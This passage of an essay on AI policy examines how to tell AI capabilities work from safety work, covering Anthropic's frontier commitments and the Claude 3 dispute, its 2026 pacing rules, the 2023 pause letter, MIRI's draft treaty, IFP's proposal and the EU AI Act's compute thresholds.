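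Human feedback clearly made AI more useful, but how much nearer it brought AGI depends on how soon others would have developed the technique, which Christiano and Conjecture had already disputed. The researcher guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, or at most about five weeks over ten years. Another participant replied that safety researchers produce an unusual share of the most valuable ideas, and gave human feedback as an example. The researcher thought the clearest accelerations by people who cared about safety, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-3, had been deliberate rather than by-products of safety work.

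### Interpretability and the Hyena architecture

Commenters on *Request* disagreed about interpretability. One argued that good interpretability tools are also debugging tools, and that engineers make much faster progress once they can see what their model is computing. Another asked for one example of a substantial advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and claimed that the research had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone offered the Hyena architecture as an example.

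*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a replacement for attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each word with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts require a lot of computation. Hyena uses long filters to combine information from across the text, and adjusts the result according to what the text contains. The computation the filters require grows much more slowly with the text's length.

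Hyena's developers used small tasks based on interpretability research to find out which properties of attention a replacement would need. One task tested induction, which means predicting that an item will be followed by whatever followed it earlier. Researchers at Anthropic had found parts of Transformers that do this and called them induction heads. A Hyena model with 335 million weights matched a Transformer at predicting text while using 20% less computation. Hyena's operator, which replaces attention, ran 100 times as fast as attention on sequences of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

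This is a good example of interpretability influencing the design of a new architecture, and "pretty much zero" was probably too confident. It is a weaker example of a decisive advance, because Poli and colleagues only tested language models with fewer than a billion weights, and the leading language models with public designs still use some form of attention. A design based on Hyena has been more successful in biology, in the Evo models of DNA.

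The measurements also miss effects that appear only after other people read the research. The researchers who described induction heads were studying existing models, so they would have found no effect on general benchmarks if they had measured it. Any effect came later, through their readers, much as ARC Evals' tests may have given AutoGPT's developers an idea. Ren and colleagues don't cover interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. To find these delayed effects, somebody would have to ask the builders of new models a few years later which results they had relied on.

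### Safer products reach the market sooner

Safety research can also speed up AI development without making any model more capable. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally injures a baby, and companies hesitate to release a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods. Fixing such a fault makes the product easier to sell, and some of the revenue may pay for the next model. The fix could also make a company too confident if it removes small failures that people would have taken as a warning of a larger one.

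In 2022, when many companies had no credible safety effort at all, Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it premature to worry that safety work creates a false sense of security, but they wanted researchers to watch for this later. Others who share their approach accept that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, but say this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same reasoning would count against even warning people about AI, since warnings also draw attention and investment to it.

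The second reply is a good reason not to avoid every activity that might make AI more attractive. The first is plausible on average, but nobody has reliably estimated the size of the effect, which must vary a lot between projects. It will be largest when a single fault is keeping a valuable product off the market. But the company then has a strong incentive to fix the fault itself, so an outside researcher who fixes it first probably brings the release forward only a little and adds just as little to safety.

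## Writing the line into promises, agreements and laws

A researcher judging her own work can use whichever definition she finds convincing. But outsiders need to be able to tell whether someone has kept a promise or obeyed a law, so the drafter has to choose something observable to stand for capabilities work.

### What Anthropic put in writing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as research "aimed at making AI systems generally better at any sort of task". This includes research that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning algorithms, so 307th's attempt to beat an Atari record would probably count. The founder of a calorie-counting app isn't trying to improve the model, so that work would fall outside the definition.

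Anthropic does capabilities research partly to give its safety teams models to study, because it thinks many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. It wrote that it generally did not publish this work because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

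Anthropic put human feedback in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", which covers new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It acknowledged that these techniques are often economically valuable, but argued that human feedback was safety research, partly because later safety methods built on it. So a project could make Claude much more attractive to customers without counting as capabilities research.

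"Generally" and "aim to" allow exceptions, and neither statement limits how good a model Anthropic may train or release, so people relied on what they heard in conversation. In a LessWrong discussion of the document, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter reported that an employee had recently said, roughly, that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front so that its research was relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack". The commenter found this strategy plausible but noted that Claude seemed to be ahead of the models the public could use.

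### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released three models called Claude 3. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024), the largest, Opus, "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". Many people on LessWrong believed the company had promised not to do this. In the comments on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, they argued about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier and whether Anthropic had ever made such a promise.

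People disagreed even about whether Opus advanced the frontier. For most tests, Anthropic compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores, and Anthropic mentioned in a footnote to its announcement that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer version. Opus may still have led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions for which nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo score. One commenter tried both models on 267 word puzzles from the New York Times, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Another person had argued from the benchmarks that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier, but decided after using it for a full day that it did, at least a little.

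Anthropic seems to have thought that Claude 3 did advance the state of the art. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion of the model that followed Claude 3, reported asking the company and being told that Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art and that Anthropic had no policy against releasing such models. That account is second-hand, but it weakens the defence that Claude 3 had only caught up. The dispute also shows that the result test is harder to apply than it looks, because the answer depended on which version of GPT-4 people compared Claude 3 with and which benchmarks they used.

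On the second question, nobody produced a written promise. One critic quoted two podcast interviews with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and thought he heavily implied that the company wouldn't push the frontier, but admitted that Amodei didn't say so in either. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had talked to Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more specific policy, under which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go first. An Anthropic employee, however, had never had that impression. Before joining, the employee had understood the strategy to be advancing capabilities for the sake of safety and thinking carefully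 about when to release models.

But a leaked pitch deck for investors predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One commenter concluded that Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz. Branwen saw no contradiction, because a company can keep its best model private and still be far enough ahead to discourage newcomers. Others doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to release a better product than its main competitor.

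These people were describing at least three different promises. Anthropic might have promised not to train a model beyond the frontier, not to release one, or not to release one that was *much* better than the existing frontier. The release of Claude 3 probably broke the second promise but perhaps not the third, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic kept the first. The version Branwen remembered would also have let the company use its best models privately for further research.

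Anthropic could have behaved badly even without a written promise. If it knew that safety-minded engineers were joining partly because they believed it would stay behind the frontier, it should have corrected them.

Anthropic did make a formal written commitment in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied development to safety measures instead of to what other companies had done. Anthropic could push the frontier as long as its safeguards kept up. Under the policy, another company's dangerous model would not excuse releasing a similar one, as a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* pointed out. That is better than a promise to stay second, which would permit anything a reckless competitor had already done. But critics who had supported Anthropic because they thought it would stay behind complained that it never clearly announced the change.

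### Anthropic in 2026

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) describes the most important line of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to pause development if models outran the company's ability to keep them safe. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it would like all companies to be required to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

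By the autumn, Anthropic's public position was very different from the one Branwen remembered. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed among his complaints its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying the release of Claude Mythos.

Amodei had also begun to argue for slowing down, and in September he proposed "pacing the frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that this meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm this, but not halting training or technical progress.

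On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and he acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

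He also announced a rule about private capabilities work. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Anthropic also wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The progress lost to such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research than the previous one, which the company can keep using. If the new model would speed research up by 10%, a 14-day wait loses 1.4 days of progress and a 90-day wait loses nine. If it would double the pace, the losses are 14 and 90 days. It is sensible that the rule holds back the most progress when a new model would speed up research sharply, but 14 days gives evaluators very little time to discover anything.

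The rule depends on purpose, which outsiders can't easily observe. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself where capabilities work ends and safety work begins, and that nobody outside the company knew the original training date or will see the new one. The objection about dates is slightly too strong, because Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. The objection about who draws the line is harder to answer. If the new model spent its first two weeks improving how well Claude follows instructions, that would probably count as alignment research under Anthropic's 2023 categories, though similar work turned GPT-3 into something customers wanted.

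Anthropic's answer is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that they will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions and question staff. An evaluator with that access could see which team asked for an experiment and which scores the team was trying to raise. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

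### A pause above GPT-4

The best-known public request for a limit on AI training is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said this was not "a pause on AI development in general", and called for research to focus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

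The letter called for a halt to training that only a handful of companies could afford, not to all capabilities work. Nearly everyone in machine learning could carry on, including a student training a small model, somebody rebuilding GPT-2, and a founder selling a product based on GPT-4.

The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable, but did not define "more powerful". A company can't be certain how powerful a model will be before training it, and OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. The pause would also have allowed a company to spend the six months testing better training methods on small models, then use them all in its next large run when the pause ended. This need not worry someone who mainly fears the release of an untested giant model, but it would worry Soares, because the six-month pause would bring less than six months of delay.

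### MIRI's ban on research

In a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both training and research. The main limit on training would be 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, basic arithmetic steps in a computer). Countries would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips where inspectors could check them.

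An H100 in a typical training run performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, Karpathy's three-hour training of a GPT-2-class model on eight chips takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly one 300th of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore makes the limit on training hard to break in secret, unless somebody combines many small groups of chips.

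Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the draft treaty's ceiling is roughly one-twentieth of the computation used to train the model that the 2023 letter used as its threshold. But a fixed ceiling permits more capable models as training methods improve. If training becomes 1.65 times as efficient each year, about the rate METR cites for GPT-2, the same amount of computation will go 20 times as far after six years, enough for a developer to match GPT-4 without exceeding the ceiling.

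This is why the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The first category includes more efficient training algorithms. The second includes methods for training one model across many scattered computers, since inspectors would struggle to find the computers. People could keep using existing AI applications, and the draft allows for exceptions in fields that the treaty's officials consider safe, such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

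This draft is hard to apply to the public contest to train GPT-2 faster. The contest uses eight chips, well below the draft's limit, but contestants are trying to find better training methods. A contestant who installs a newer software library would presumably be allowed to, while one who invents another optimizer like Muon would be doing prohibited research. She may not know that her idea is an advance until the experiment has worked.

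Inspectors can count chips, but to find prohibited research they would have to interview scientists, read what they publish and rely on whistleblowers. There is precedent for restricting research, since many countries already do so for chemical and biological weapons. Restricting AI research would be harder, because the experiments need no rare material and much of the forbidden knowledge is also useful for ordinary software.

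### Slowing automated research but not products

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not specify when anyone should use these tools to slow down, or exactly what the slowdown should apply to.

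The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that generally favours faster innovation, found the request too vague to judge and proposed a more precise version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research into safety research, defences for society at large, or getting existing AI to more users.

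The calorie app and the hospital calendar assistant would be among those to benefit. IFP wants more product work, which someone using the effect test may consider harmful because it pays for the next model. IFP's criteria include limiting only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and not slowing the spread of existing capabilities. IFP is also not concerned with the student or the reproducer, unless AI systems are doing their research on a very large scale.

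IFP says that capabilities might still improve much faster under its plan than they do today. Soares would hardly consider this stopping. But IFP hopes that conditional thresholds will let people who expect different futures agree. For example, someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research gives up nothing by accepting a limit that applies only if that happens.

IFP does not yet say where the thresholds should be. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to set them, with funding of at least $84 million a year. It also wants companies to publish how often people check the AI's work and how much computing power goes to each kind of task, including experiments that AI designed. But it opposes making these disclosures compulsory, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents. A threshold based on the degree of automation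 would then depend largely on figures that companies volunteer, like Anthropic's 26%, unless government staff working inside the companies could check them.

The spending is also hard to verify. If a company promises to move its chips from research to serving customers, the chips will run a model that writes answers in both cases. In reinforcement learning, those answers are then used to train the next model. An inspector who sees only that the chips are busy can't tell the two uses apart. IFP therefore wants the government and industry to build verification technology before anyone needs it.

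IFP describes a bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on unreleased models that have "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted to. This fits Ngo's view that capability is a property of systems, not of research projects, and it would spare officials from classifying thousands of experiments. But the company would run the tests, and "materially" could mean 5% or 50%.

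### The European Union's one-third rule

The laws already in force mostly draw the line by computing power. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on who counts as a provider. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, but their duties cover only the modification.

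Suppose a founder adapts an open model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit is a third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the model further for a week on eight H100s would use about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a 500th of the limit. She would need almost ten years to reach the limit on those chips. A company with 1,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days.

If she can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Eight chips can do that much computing in four months. For models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵. A founder near the limit therefore has a good reason to choose a model whose developer publishes how much computing it took.

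The Commission needed to decide who answers for a model after several companies have worked on it, not to slow AI down. A clear threshold that exempts nearly all small firms is useful for that purpose. It would be a poor measure of capabilities work, since a clever change that needs 1% of the original computing can matter far more than a clumsy one that needs 40%. The one-third rule also allows larger modifications to larger models. Someone could use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train and still not become a provider, even though that is twice the amount at which a new model is presumed risky.

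The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it does not cover a student's private experiment. Training a copy of GPT-2 takes far less compute than the 10²³ FLOP threshold, even if the copy is published. Someone who reproduces and publishes a large modern model is a provider, but has lighter duties if the model is open and does not carry systemic risk.

### Compute, purpose and topic compared

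Here is how each rule would treat the people in the earlier sections:

| Rule | Student with a small model | Reproducer of an older model | Founder building on others' models | Private research at a frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it uses the newest model and aims at capabilities |
| 2023 pause letter | Free to continue | Free to continue | Free to continue | Stops only for training runs beyond GPT-4 |
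| MIRI's draft | Allowed, except for research on better training methods | Allowed below the limits on computing | Allowed with existing applications | Prohibited if it advances towards superintelligence |
| IFP's proposal | Not a target | Not a target | Encouraged | Covered above a threshold of risk from automation |
| EU guidelines | Exempt while she only experiments | Provider if the released model took over 10²³ FLOP | Provider if the modification exceeds one third | Largely exempt before release, with exceptions for the largest models |

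Computing power is the easiest of the three criteria to check. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and a regulator can set a threshold before the work begins. But a model's abilities also depend on the methods used to build it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required full safety tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. According to the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that model solved 64% of the problems in an internal programming test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but did not reach the fourfold threshold. One commenter thought a near doubling on such a relevant test should have been enough to require the full safety tests. Scaffolding can fall outside a limit on computing power altogether, because it involves no training.

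A rule based on the amount of computing also covers work that few people object to. A very large weather-forecasting model, for example, may need as many chips as a language model. MIRI allows exceptions for such work, but officials then have to judge what a model is for, which a numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

A rule based on purpose can distinguish the weather model from the language model, and it covers a small experiment whose only use is to improve the next frontier model. Outsiders can sometimes infer a purpose from conduct. If a team calls its project safety research but stops work whenever the programming scores fail to rise, an evaluator can conclude that the project is meant to raise those scores. The evaluator would need access to people and documents, which only the company or a court can provide. The rule also doesn't settle how to classify projects that genuinely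 have two purposes. In its September figures, Anthropic counted computing that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. A written rule could do the same, though the company would still judge what "equally" means.

An agreement could draw the line by research topic. A funder or journal can see that a proposal is about more efficient training without asking about the author's motives. But the wording of a proposal is easy to change, and topics are a poor guide to consequences. A list of dangerous research topics drawn up in 2017 might well have left out machine translation, which produced the Transformer. A list broad enough to include everything that has turned out to be useful for capabilities would also cover much of interpretability. Prohibiting a topic may also move the research from universities to companies that don't publish, where outsiders are less likely to notice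 it.

MIRI combines two of the criteria, limiting chips and banning research into better training methods, because each makes up for some of what the other misses. The limit on chips restricts what anyone can do with a much better training method if a researcher breaks the ban and finds one. The ban makes such discoveries less likely, which keeps the limit on chips effective for longer. The combination is much more intrusive than the 2023 letter or the European guidelines, and makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is correspondingly large.

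Only MIRI's rule could make a student's home experiment illegal, and none of these drafters had such experiments in mind. If she found a way to train small models 20% faster and told nobody, an inspector would have little evidence except her notes. If she took the method to a frontier company, the company could use it in its next model without breaking the European rules or the terms of the 2023 letter, as long as the model was no more powerful than GPT-4.
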